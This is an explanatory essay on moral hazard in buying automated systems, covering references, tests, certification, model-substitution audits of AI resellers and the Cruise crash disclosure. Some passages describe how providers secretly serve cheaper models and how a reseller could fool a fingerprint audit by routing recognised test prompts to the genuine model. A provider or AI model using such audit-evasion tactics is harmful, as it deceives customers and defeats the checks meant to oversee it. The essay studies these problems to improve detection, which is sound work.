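# Reducing moral hazard in automated systems through vetting, testing and certification

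## What a buyer of an automated system cannot see

Moral hazard arises when one party decides how much care to take and another bears part of the consequences. The term comes from insurance, where companies worried that a customer with a fire policy would grow careless about fire. Economists took it up in the 1960s and dropped its suggestion of bad character. In their usage, even a decent firm is subject to moral hazard whenever nobody else can observe its conduct and the consequences fall partly on someone else.

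An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little moment-to-moment human control, such as a delivery drone, a self-driving car or a program that answers customers' questions. The firm that builds it decides how thoroughly to test it, and the firm that runs it decides how closely to supervise it. Buyers, insurers and regulators have to deal with the results, but they see little of either decision. To learn more, they can vet the supplier by examining its identity, record and references before signing a contract. They can also test the system or ask for certification, which is a third party's statement that the product or supplier meets a specified standard.

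### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

Economists call the party that delegates a task and bears the result the principal, and the party that acts for it the agent. When a homeowner hires a builder to mend a roof, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. When a hospital buys a system for reading scans, the hospital is the principal and the software company that supplies the system is the agent. In computing, an AI agent is software that plans and takes actions with little human supervision. From here on, "agent" alone means a person or, usually, a firm, and the software is always called an "AI agent".

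Information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) gives the example of a job candidate, who knows more about their own competence than the employer does. He compares this to a business that wants to use a general-purpose AI assistant for a specialised task but can hardly tell beforehand whether the assistant can do the task.

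Adverse selection arises when a buyer cannot see a quality that exists before the contract. The standard example is the used car, from George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer a price that reflects the average. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average car on offer gets worse and the price falls again.

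Customers pay by use for online access to AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, and some buy it from unofficial resellers who charge less or serve countries that the developer does not. These customers see only the text that comes back. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three of these resellers at 24 endpoints, which are addresses that each answer requests for one named model. They used fingerprinting, which means sending questions whose answers tend to differ from model to model, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed the check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

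Zhang and colleagues say that because fingerprints are probabilistic, a match with another model is evidence of a swap but not proof. They add that a poor score does not identify its cause, and that neither result shows what the reseller intended. They do not apply their figures to the 14 other resellers they identified. Still, a customer would want to know about a gap of nearly 47 points on the same questions before paying, and a customer who cannot detect it has no reason to pay an honest reseller more than a dishonest one.

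Moral hazard proper concerns what the agent does once the deal is in place. A driver whose insurance covers every scratch has little reason to take care when backing up near a pole. With automated systems, the same trade as before can create this problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can covertly replace the model a customer is paying for with a cheaper one to save on running costs. The service may have been exactly as described on the day the customer signed up. Zhang and colleagues note that an endpoint that passes their checks in one period may not be serving the same model in the next.

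The two problems arise at different times, but in practice a buyer tends to have both. Kolt observes that goals that are hard to express as a performance measure before an AI agent starts work are also hard to measure afterwards. A business that could not tell beforehand whether the assistant would do the specialised task well may still be unable to tell afterwards whether it did.

### Who answers for the software

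Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that an agency relationship requires the agreement of both sides, and that present AI agents cannot really give theirs. They still describe software as the agent in a range of cases where the description is natural, such as when a radiologist delegates the first reading of a scan to an imaging system or a traveller delegates the booking of a trip.

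For questions of contract, it is useful to treat firms as the principals and agents. In the clearest case, the buyer is the principal and the developer is the agent. The buyer delegates work, and the developer decides how much data to collect, how many unusual situations to test and which known faults to leave for later. An insurer is likewise the principal of a deployer, the firm that puts a system to use. The insurer pays for accidents, while the deployer decides whether to train its staff, install updates and keep the machines out of places where they work poorly. Members of the public are principals in a looser sense. People who share a road with a self-driving car have no contract with its manufacturer, but they bear some of the consequences of its choices, and a regulator acts for them by granting or refusing a licence. The same firm can be both principal and agent. A warehouse, for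 example, is the principal of its forklift supplier and the agent of its insurer.

The reason to look past the machine is that the usual remedies for moral hazard work on the agent's own interests. A principal can share profits with an agent, fine it, dismiss it or damage its reputation. Kolt argues that these tools do not carry over to AI agents, quoting the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Developers could try to make an AI agent care about money, but Kolt thinks this would probably backfire. An agent with its own finances to protect would have a conflict of interest with its user, which is the problem agency law exists to control.

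Kolt also objects that pay addresses the wrong fault. A chief executive who favours himself over the shareholders lacks motivation to serve them. An AI agent may instead lack competence, which a bonus cannot supply. For example, it may give a customer wrong information about a company's policy because the question was unlike anything in its training data. However, the firm decided how many unfamiliar questions to try before releasing the system. The machine's incompetence often results from a firm's decision about how much effort to make, and financial incentives can influence that decision.

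Some recent evidence suggests that "not moved by pay" is too simple a description of the newest models. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, put AI models into a text game based on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of moral hazard in teams. A model could answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and bear a further cost to uncover a danger hidden from its partner. In the cleanest version, the partner followed a script and Malenfant varied the model's share of the team's reward. With two players, helping left the model better off only if its share was above 0.35 plus the cost, so at a cost of 0.10 a model maximizing its own reward would switch to helping at 0.45. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted points, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030 over nine costs.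 Anthropic's Fable 5 hardly responded to changes in its share. It helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it could work out the payoffs correctly.

Some models act on a private payoff when a designer gives them one, and others do not. But the payoffs in the experimental game were points, with no money or penalty attached. A buyer still cannot withhold a fee from the software or sue it, and still has to ask the developer whether a given model tends to act on a private payoff.

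Legal writers have mostly reached the same conclusion about who should have an incentive to prevent harm. In *Liability for Robots*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi start from the premise that robots are "insensitive to threats of legal liability" and add that an ordinary car owner can do little about defective code. Their sequel, *Liability for robots II* (2021), proposes that operators and victims should pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers for all the rest, so that manufacturers have a reason to invest in safer designs. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. He also warns against tying liability to control, since a firm could then escape liability by controlling its AI agents less.

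The buyer may still bear some responsibility. Gabison and Xian explain that under American law, a principal who fails to take reasonable care in choosing an agent may be liable for negligent selection, and one who fails to watch over it may be liable for negligent supervision. They see a case for holding the AI provider strictly liable, meaning liable however careful it was, because users are poorly placed to find defects and often unable to fix them. Providers resist this because they cannot foresee every way customers will use the system. Gabison and Xian expect providers and customers to divide the risk by contract once the law makes clear who is liable by default.

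*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model and client firms that build products on it. Both can spend on safety, but the paper assumes that the provider faces no liability for accidents and no direct loss of reputation. The stated reason is that the provider does not fully control how clients use the AI model. Where this assumption holds, the provider has reason to invest in safety only as far as the investment raises its profits.

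### The NASA paper

*On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* (Morris, Maddalon and Miner, 2020), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, defines moral hazard as a situation in which someone "feels more comfortable taking undue risks" because the other party would bear any losses. It distinguishes risks that one party shifts onto another from risks that people shift onto a machine by relying on it too much. When the first kind involves adverse selection, the paper recommends gathering more information, including through background checks, references, testing and certification, and then adjusting the terms of the contract to what the parties have learned. For dealings between principal and agent, it adds monitoring, warranties, deductibles, collateral and similar measures.

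Morris and colleagues give the example of Billy, a schoolboy with a student permit to fly drones, who buys an autonomous one to film his marching band in a parade. The seller in effect guarantees that the drone is safe and does not mention that it routinely loses navigation and communication. During the parade it loses both and comes down on the head of Melissa, the flute player, who is cut and goes to hospital. Morris and colleagues think Billy should have asked how anyone had verified the drone, sought out people with experience of it, and asked who would be responsible if a defect hurt someone. He could also have arranged the deal so that the seller had no motive to lie. They would not call it moral hazard if the seller had sold the drone "as is", disclosing the faults he knew of and promising nothing.

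The paper uses the term "moral hazard" loosely in this example. The seller knew about the fault before the sale, so an economist would call this adverse selection. The same is true of the paper's health-insurance example, in which people sign up only once they are ill. A reference from another owner might well have prevented Melissa's injuries, but the paper does not separate this from the question of whether a reference would also have made a supplier work more carefully after the sale.

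Morris and colleagues call their paper "speculative in nature", say that they are extrapolating from recent trends, and admit that its eventual relevance is uncertain. Their prescription takes up a few sentences. They give no data on how often a reference or a test misleads, and no method for working out how much a price, a warranty or a machine's permissions should change in response.

### A warehouse buys forklifts

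In an invented example, a warehouse orders a fleet of autonomous forklifts. The supplier builds the fleet to order, so it does most of the engineering after the two sides have signed the contract, and the warehouse cannot see how carefully it does this work. Careful engineering includes testing the forklifts among narrow aisles, badly stacked pallets and people on foot, and correcting any problems found. It costs the supplier $20,000 more than cursory engineering and raises the probability of a year without serious failure from 0.6 to 0.9. Such a year is worth $300,000 to the warehouse, and a year with a serious failure is worth nothing.

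| | Careful engineering | Cursory engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost to the supplier | 20 | 0 |
| Probability of a year without serious failure | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected value to the buyer | 270 | 180 |
| Expected value less engineering cost | 250 | 180 |
| Supplier's earnings at a fixed price *P* | *P* − 20 | *P* |

Careful work is worth doing. It raises the fleet's expected value by 90, from 180 to 270, and costs 20, so the two parties have 70 more to share.

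Suppose the warehouse and the supplier agree on a fixed price of 220. If the supplier does the careful work, it keeps 200 and the warehouse comes out 50 ahead on average. If it skimps, it keeps all 220 and the warehouse loses 40 on average. The supplier keeps more by skimping at any fixed price *P*, because careful work leaves it with only *P* − 20. A warehouse that understands this will pay no more than 180, the value of a cursory fleet, and will get a cursory fleet. The supplier then earns at most 180 instead of the 200 it could have earned from the careful deal, which it would have preferred if it could have made its promise believable.

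In Holmström's terms, which Malenfant's game borrows, the effort is worth more to the two parties together than it costs, but the party that must make it receives too small a share of the benefit. Under a fixed price, the supplier receives none of the extra 90.

Requiring "careful engineering" in the contract does not help, since neither the warehouse nor a court can observe whether the supplier complied. One year's experience does not settle the question either, because a carefully engineered forklift still has a 10% chance of serious failure during the year, while a cursorily engineered one has a 40% chance.

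The example assumes that both sides care only about expected sums of money and that the supplier is not worried about its next customer. It also leaves out the harm to a worker hit by a forklift. A supplier with a reputation to protect might do the careful work even at a fixed price, but the warehouse would need some way to identify such a supplier.

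## Whether a check before signing can reduce moral hazard

An economist could object that references, tests and certificates address the wrong problem. Before signing, a buyer can learn only about things that already exist, such as a supplier's record or the quality of a finished machine. Moral hazard comes from what the supplier does afterwards, which depends on what the contract rewards, and a check doesn't change those rewards. If the warehouse inspects a demonstration forklift, likes it and orders a fleet at a fixed price of 220, the supplier still earns 20 more by skimping.

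The objection applies more to Morris and colleagues' wording than to their advice. They recommend checks before signing only for adverse selection and list other remedies for conduct after signing. But one of those remedies is "dealing with those who are reputable", and a buyer chooses whom to deal with before signing.

The objection that a check before signing cannot reduce moral hazard is correct for a fleet that the supplier builds to order at a fixed price with no future business at stake. It holds more widely only if every supplier responds to the same contract in the same way, the effort that matters comes after the check, and the buyer does not use the results after signing.

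### Suppliers with something to lose

Suppose the forklift supplier would lose some future orders after a serious failure. Careful engineering costs 20 and lowers the probability of failure from 0.4 to 0.1, so it pays if the orders at risk are worth more than 20/0.3, or about 66.7. At a price of 220, a supplier that would lose orders worth 100 keeps 190 on average if it is careful and 180 if it skimps. A supplier that would lose orders worth only 50 keeps 195 if it is careful and 200 if it skimps.

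The warehouse offers both suppliers the same contract and cannot observe the engineering of either. It still gets a carefully engineered fleet if it chooses the first supplier and a hastily engineered one if it chooses the second. The check has to uncover a hidden quality, how much the supplier would lose by being careless, but choosing a supplier on that quality changes the conduct the warehouse gets after the sale.

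A supplier paid a fixed price, with nothing else at stake, would earn more by skipping the careful work even if that work cost it only 1. Choosing a supplier with low costs for careful work would therefore not be enough.

A buyer can sometimes see before signing that a supplier has little to lose. Of the 17 unofficial resellers of AI models that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals without transparent identities, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time the paper was written. A reseller that can close and reopen under another name loses little if a customer catches it cheating. However, Zhang and colleagues tested the models behind only three of the services, so they could not establish whether registered resellers are more honest. A supplier can also come to have less to lose after signing, for example if it is about to go bankrupt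 or leave the market.

### Effort that is already in the product

Unlike the made-to-order fleet, much software is designed, trained and tested by its developer before most customers arrive. The product already reflects how careful the developer was, so testing it gives indirect evidence of past conduct. A developer who expects the test also has a reason to work harder beforehand.

Suppose the supplier now finishes the fleet first, and the warehouse tests it and buys it only if it passes. A carefully engineered fleet passes with probability 0.95 and a cursory one with probability 0.2. Let *m* be the supplier's margin on a sale, meaning how much better off it is with the sale than without it. The margin leaves out the 20 for careful engineering, which the supplier has already spent by the time of the test. On average, the supplier earns:

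- 0.95*m* − 20 if it is careful
- 0.2*m* if it skimps

Careful work is more profitable for the supplier when 0.75*m* is greater than 20, so the margin *m* has to exceed about 26.7. If the whole price of 220 counts as margin, the supplier earns 189 on average with careful work and 44 with cursory work. Cursory work therefore earns 145 less than careful work, whereas without the test it earned 20 more. The test creates this incentive even though the warehouse still cannot see the engineering and pays no bonus for careful work.

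The required margin equals the cost of care divided by the difference between the two pass rates, so it is very large when the test is weak. If cursory fleets passed with probability 0.9, the margin would have to exceed 400, and the warehouse would never pay that for a fleet worth 270. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If the supplier could submit the same fleet up to five times, and luck alone decided each result, a cursory fleet would pass at least once with probability 0.67, and the required margin would rise to about 61.

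A buyer can also undo the effect by bargaining the supplier's margin down too far. With a margin of 25, the supplier would earn 3.75 from careful work and 5 from cursory work, so it would choose cursory work and hope to pass. At the threshold of 26.7, it earns about 5.3 after paying for the careful engineering. The warehouse has to leave the supplier this surplus, which economists call a rent, because it cannot observe the work directly.

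The arrangement also loses some value because one careful fleet in twenty fails the check and goes unsold. The two sides together gain 236.5 on average, compared with 250 if the warehouse could trust the supplier and 180 from a cursory fleet. All of this assumes that the warehouse would refuse a fleet that failed, though it may not want to if it believes the supplier was careful.

### Minimum standards for AI models

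A regulator can make a similar threat to a whole market by requiring AI models to meet a minimum standard. Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University studies this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), using a model of an AI provider and its client firms. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm decides how much of its own safety data to add, and the firms then compete for customers. More data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before.

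Without regulation, each firm in the model has a target for total safety training and makes up any shortfall left by the provider. Competition generally pushes this target above the level that would maximize the industry's joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of what the safer system is worth to the firms. The firms would jointly pay for more training, but negotiating fees separately does not produce it.

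Tsoy finds that an audited minimum for the firms' finished products changes nothing if they would have met it anyway. A higher minimum forces them to do more, and the provider does at least as much as before. An audited minimum for the provider never lowers the combined contribution, but Tsoy's formulas imply that it may not raise it. As long as a firm is still adding to the provider's contribution to reach its own target, it cuts its contribution by exactly as much as the provider's effective contribution grows. The total rises only when the provider's required share alone exceeds the firm's target. A moderate minimum can still raise profits when the total stays the same, because the provider's data serves every firm at once.

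Higher fines for accidents also increase investment in the model, because they make each accident more expensive. Fines and strict audits both reduce profits, and Tsoy warns that firms may then adopt AI more slowly or the provider may leave the market.

These results assume that the regulator enforces the standard perfectly, with a proper audit procedure, large enough fines and only a fixed administrative cost. For the forklifts, this would mean a test that cursory work never passes. The model can therefore describe how firms respond to a standard they cannot evade, but it does not show that real audits are that reliable. It also assumes that firms are alike, and it covers ordinary errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. The welfare measure in the main analysis excludes harm to consumers from accidents.

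### A baseline for later comparison

A check before signing can also be useful afterwards if the buyer keeps the results. The warehouse could run the new forklifts over a fixed course and record their stopping distances and dropped pallets. If it repeats the course every few months, it can show the supplier any decline in performance. If the warehouse had no initial measurements, the supplier could reply that the forklifts had always driven that way.

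For AI models, these comparisons have become very cheap. When asked to pick a number at random, models tend to pick some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this tendency in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They wrote five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, then sent each prompt 1,000 times to a source they trusted and stored how often each answer came back. To audit a reseller, they send each prompt 50 times and test whether the answers follow the same distribution. They combine the results into one statistic, giving the most weight to the prompts on which the two sources differ most clearly.

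Miao and colleagues tested this audit on 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models in their cost analysis, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. The stored baseline cost between $0.06 and $0.96 to collect, and each audit of 250 requests cost less than $0.05.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared services with their own past behaviour. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from 10 providers and recorded the log probabilities that came back. These measure how likely the model was to continue with each of several words or word fragments. They found nine likely changes at Fireworks in the equivalent of 4.1 years of tracking a single endpoint, and 11 at Chutes in the equivalent of 13 years.

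Hourly tracking of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return the log probabilities the method needs. The method also reacts to new hardware or software, which the researchers do not try to distinguish from a new model. A deviation therefore gives the buyer grounds to ask the provider what happened, but does not prove that the provider cut corners.

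The objection is partly right, because a baseline measurement gives a supplier nothing to fear unless someone repeats it later and the supplier loses something if the result is bad.

### Updates and cheaper operation

The calculation for the finished fleet covers only the supplier's work on the version the warehouse tested. A supplier that sends new software three months later has to decide again how carefully to test it. The warehouse could put the update through the same test, but it has already paid for the fleet. Unless the contract makes some further payment depend on the result, the supplier's margin on the second test is zero, so it has no financial reason to test the update carefully.

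Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators tend to assess a model once and assume that the provider keeps serving the same one. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The incidents show how easily a service can change after an assessment, although none of these changes was made to save money.

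Running costs give suppliers a more direct incentive to lower quality after the sale. A forklift supplier that provides remote supervision could assign 30 machines to one operator instead of 10, and no test of the machines before the sale would reveal this. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers of AI models may switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy.

### Serving a cheaper model than the one sold

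In the most extreme case, the provider passes the test with one model and then serves a cheaper one. Miao and colleagues collected list prices in September 2026, when OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word) for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that bought at these prices, charged for Sol and served Luna would save $9.50 per million tokens, and could start the day after the customer's test. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) treats this as moral hazard and studies contracts that pay according to the measured quality of the output.

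Cai and colleagues examined whether a customer without access to the provider's systems could detect that the provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model. They evaluated statistical comparisons of the text, scores on standard question sets and comparisons of log probabilities. They also considered several ways a provider might cheat. It might serve a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing power. It might send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise the standard questions and answer those with the real one.

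They found that methods relying on text alone have serious limits, especially when the substitute closely resembles the original or the provider adapts to the audit. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services do not disclose them.

Providers substitute models or make undisclosed changes often enough for this to matter. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the original models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 served a different distribution of answers. They could do this because Meta publishes the originals, but customers of a closed model have no original to compare against.

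Detection has improved since Cai and colleagues' tests. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu et al. (2026) report detecting quantized and substituted models better than earlier methods, using queries that a provider would find hard to recognise as an audit. The auditor must run an authentic copy of the model, so their test does not help with closed models either. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), every set of test prompts exposed a 4-bit copy of a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). With smaller models, detection depended on the prompts.

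The audit by Miao and colleagues needs only text and works on closed models, but a reseller that recognises the five prompts could send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. An honest reseller can also fail the audit, because small changes to settings or hidden instructions shift some models' answers.

Cai and colleagues suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can produce cryptographic proof of which program they are running. This would let a customer check which model is running instead of guessing from its answers. The provider has to install the hardware and agree to supply the proof, so a customer who wants this protection has to ask for it before signing.

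## References, background checks and track records

A customer who can confirm which program is running still does not know how the supplier behaves once it has been paid. A first-time buyer can learn this only from earlier customers. For example, the operators of another warehouse can say how often their forklifts stopped without warning, how long the supplier took to repair them and whether the last update made them worse.

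A reference is informative partly because referees who lie can lose the trust of others. If a warehouse manager praises a bad supplier to others in the trade, they will stop asking for the manager's opinion or stop believing it. A referee has much to lose by lying when the two sides expect to deal with each other again, but an anonymous reviewer has almost nothing to lose. The referee's own interests matter too. Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, suggest that former employers may be more credible than a job seeker's friends, because their incentives are closer to the hiring firm's and they have seen the person at work.

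### Who picks the referees

Suppose the forklift supplier has ten earlier customers and was either careful with all of them, giving each a 0.9 chance of a year without serious failure, or cursory with all of them, giving each a 0.6 chance. The warehouse picks three of the ten at random, and all three report a year without serious failure. The probability of three such reports is 0.73 if the supplier was careful and 0.22 if it was cursory. The reports are therefore evidence of care, since they are about 3.4 times as likely from a careful supplier's customers.

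If the supplier picks the three referees, the warehouse learns almost nothing from them, even if they are honest. A cursory supplier with ten customers has at least three satisfied ones about 99% of the time, and a careful supplier practically always does, so the warehouse would hear the same praise about either one.

A buyer can ask for the whole customer list, including customers who have left, and choose whom to call instead of relying on references the supplier picked. A background check adds records that the supplier did not select, such as company registrations, lawsuits, recalls and the crash reports that some regulators collect.

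### Experiments with references

References can still be useful when the candidate chooses the referee. Abel and colleagues studied young job seekers in South Africa who could choose their referee and read the letter before deciding whether to use it. The researchers gave 441 of them a one-page form asking a former employer to rate skills such as numeracy and reliability, and 31% brought it back completed. The researchers then sent 2,050 applications to real vacancies on these people's behalf, attaching the letter to some of each person's applications but not others.

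With the letter, the share of applications that got any employer response rose from 4.2% to 6.7%, and the share that led to an interview request rose from 2.4% to 3.9%. Women accounted for the gain.

The letters also helped employers identify abler applicants. Each job seeker had taken an aptitude test, but employers never saw the results. Without a letter, a job seeker at the ninetieth percentile of ability was 1.8 percentage points more likely to get a response than one at the tenth. With a letter, the gap was 6.3 points.

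Employers seem to have distrusted perfect letters. Higher ratings brought more interviews except at the very top of the scale, where the interview rate dropped sharply. The employers were wrong, since applicants with perfect letters did best on the aptitude test, although there were only about 15 of them. A buyer who dismisses every glowing reference may therefore reject some good suppliers.

In a second experiment, with 1,267 people, Abel and colleagues encouraged a random half to get a reference letter. Three months later, employment among the encouraged women was 5.9 percentage points higher than the 11.7% in the comparison group. The researchers found no effect for men, and the combined effect for men and women was too small to distinguish from chance.

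Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, created track records by hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and posting either a detailed or a coarse public evaluation of each. Being hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and so did receiving the more detailed evaluation.

Both studies are about people looking for work, so their results may not apply to firms that sell machines. They also measure how well employers select workers. Neither shows that workers tried harder on the next job because they knew someone would write about their performance.

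### Why ratings drift upward

Online marketplaces collect references on a huge scale by asking each buyer to rate the seller. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) found that the share of workers receiving the top five-star rating on one large freelance marketplace rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Filippas and colleagues checked whether the workers had improved by looking at other signs of employer satisfaction. For ten months the platform had also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Average private ratings fell over that period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public.

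The researchers also trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the stars from the wording. Applied to later reviews, it predicted a much smaller increase than occurred. They attribute more than half of the six-year rise to lower standards. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35 to 45% or more, so the figure depends on the method. The version that Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) published in *Marketing Science* reports rising ratings in five marketplaces, so the problem is not confined to one site.

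Some employers told the platform that they feared retaliation, and others said that they did not want to harm the worker. Either motive explains why ratings are too high. Filippas and colleagues argue that ratings keep rising because readers judge each one against the current average. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating harms a worker, so considerate employers give five, and the average rises again.

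Employers apparently rated workers more leniently once their ratings had consequences, even when the ratings were anonymous. When the platform began to publish the private ratings, it combined them in batches so that a worker usually could not tell who had given which. The ratings still started rising at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed.

Customers of an automated system probably have at least as much reason to be polite, since many still depend on the supplier for updates and repairs. The warehouse would do better to ask them in private and to ask for facts, such as how many pallets the forklifts dropped in March, which are harder to distort than a mark out of five. Abel and colleagues found something similar with their form. About 73% of the hiring managers they interviewed thought it was more effective than the letters they usually received, most often because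 it gave information on specific skills.

### Reputation as an incentive

References also affect how a supplier behaves if it knows that future buyers will ask its current customers about its work. As before, careful engineering is profitable for the supplier if a serious failure would cost it more than about 66.7 in future business.

Suppose the forklift supplier sells one fleet a year and earns 30 on each after paying for careful engineering. If a serious failure becomes known, it never sells another. It values money a year from now at 90% of money today. Let *V* be the value of its business at the start of a year, provided that its record is clean and it always works carefully:

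*V* = 30 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *V*

One 0.9 is the discount for waiting a year, and the other is the chance of getting through the year without a failure. This gives a *V* of about 158, so keeping a clean record until next year is worth 0.9 × 158, or 142, today. Skimping this year would save 20 but raise the chance of losing the record by 0.3, for an expected loss of about 43. Because that loss is larger than the saving, the supplier does the careful work even at a fixed price and with nobody watching.

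This depends on customers hearing about failures. If only one failure in four becomes known, a clean record is easier to keep and its value rises to about 220. But skimping now raises the chance of losing that record by only 0.075. The expected loss of about 17 is less than the 20 saved, so the supplier skimps.

The same incentive gives a supplier a reason to hide its failures, because revealing one could lose it a record worth 142. If half of all hidden failures were discovered, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed 142, on top of the lost business, for reporting to be the better choice. If only a quarter were discovered, the penalty would have to exceed 426. A reputation system for dangerous machines therefore needs a duty to report failures, with a separate penalty for hiding them.

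### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

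According to the order, Cruise met the department the next day and showed it a video that ended at the first stop, without mentioning that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department also suspended the permit for driverless testing but still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver on board.

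Cruise disputed this at the time, saying it had shown the department the complete video (The Robot Report). The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated, and Cruise published its report. According to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), the firm did not conclude that Cruise had misled regulators on purpose. It found that Cruise had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection repeatedly froze it, and that the employees present did not mention what the regulators had probably missed. They preferred to let the "video speak for itself", in the report's words (Fortune, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then, according to Luu's summary of the report.

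The 20 feet of dragging were the most important part of the crash for judging the software. A human driver had caused the first impact, and the Cruise car then braked hard for the person thrown in front of it, which is roughly what one would hope. But the software then moved the car again, which exposed a fault. According to Cruise, the system had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Leaving out the dragging made strong evidence against the car look almost like evidence in its favour.

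Federal rules were more specific about what Cruise had to disclose. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires a written description of the events before, during and after a crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, explains in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise's report left out the dragging, although Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon. Cruise did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash. Sending the video was no defence because the rule required a written account. Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement and a separate $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA.

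Cruise also reviewed its own earlier crash reports and amended four that it found lacked necessary details about how the automated system had behaved. An insurer or buyer who relied on the original reports, or on incident data pooled from them, could not have known that anything was missing.

### Versions, copies and new names

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Newsday reported. If the update fixed the fault, the crash is weaker evidence about the updated cars, but so is every uneventful mile driven on the old software. A builder who learns from a mistake is still largely the same builder, whereas an update can change how a machine behaves in situations that had never caused problems. Chauvin and colleagues' tracking of AI models suggests that customers may not be told when the version changes.

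A useful record would therefore state which version it describes and where that version worked. The freelance marketplace does something roughly similar by displaying a worker's score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. Filippas and colleagues also cite Kokkodis and Ipeirotis, who found that ratings predict later performance better when they account for the category of job. For a forklift, the category might be defined by the width of the aisles, or by whether people work on foot among the machines.

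Software has an advantage over a human worker because its copies share a record. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) builds this into a model of labour markets for AI agents. An AI agent in the model can work on many jobs at once, limited mainly by the cost of computing, so it can build in a day a record that would take a person years. Its reputation is what clients believe about its abilities given its whole history. The developer also has more at stake, because one copy's mistake can lose work for the others. However, copies tend to fail in the same circumstances, so a thousand successes on level floors are weak evidence that a robot can handle a ramp.

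None of this helps if a supplier can escape a bad record by changing its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick pointed out that when names are free, newcomers have to be treated worse than established traders, or nobody would bother to protect a name. In the forklift example, if a supplier can reopen under a new name after a failure and recover its standing after one clean year, it loses only the discount a newcomer must give on its first fleet. That discount would have to be about 74 before careful work paid. A warehouse that thought half of all newcomers were careful would value their fleets at 225 instead of 270, a difference of only 45.

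Several proposals would make it harder for AI agents to discard their names. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information such as its certificates or past incidents. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain first proposed in August 2025, describes three public registries: one for AI agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients and one for independent checks of their work. The standard includes a warning that someone could create many false identities to praise a single AI agent. Each identity in ERC-8004 is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good record without having earned it.

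An identifier ties a track record to a name, but the name still has to be traceable to a firm with something to lose. The identifier also has to change, or at least carry a note, when the program behind it changes. Otherwise a developer could build a good record with one model and use it to win trust for another.

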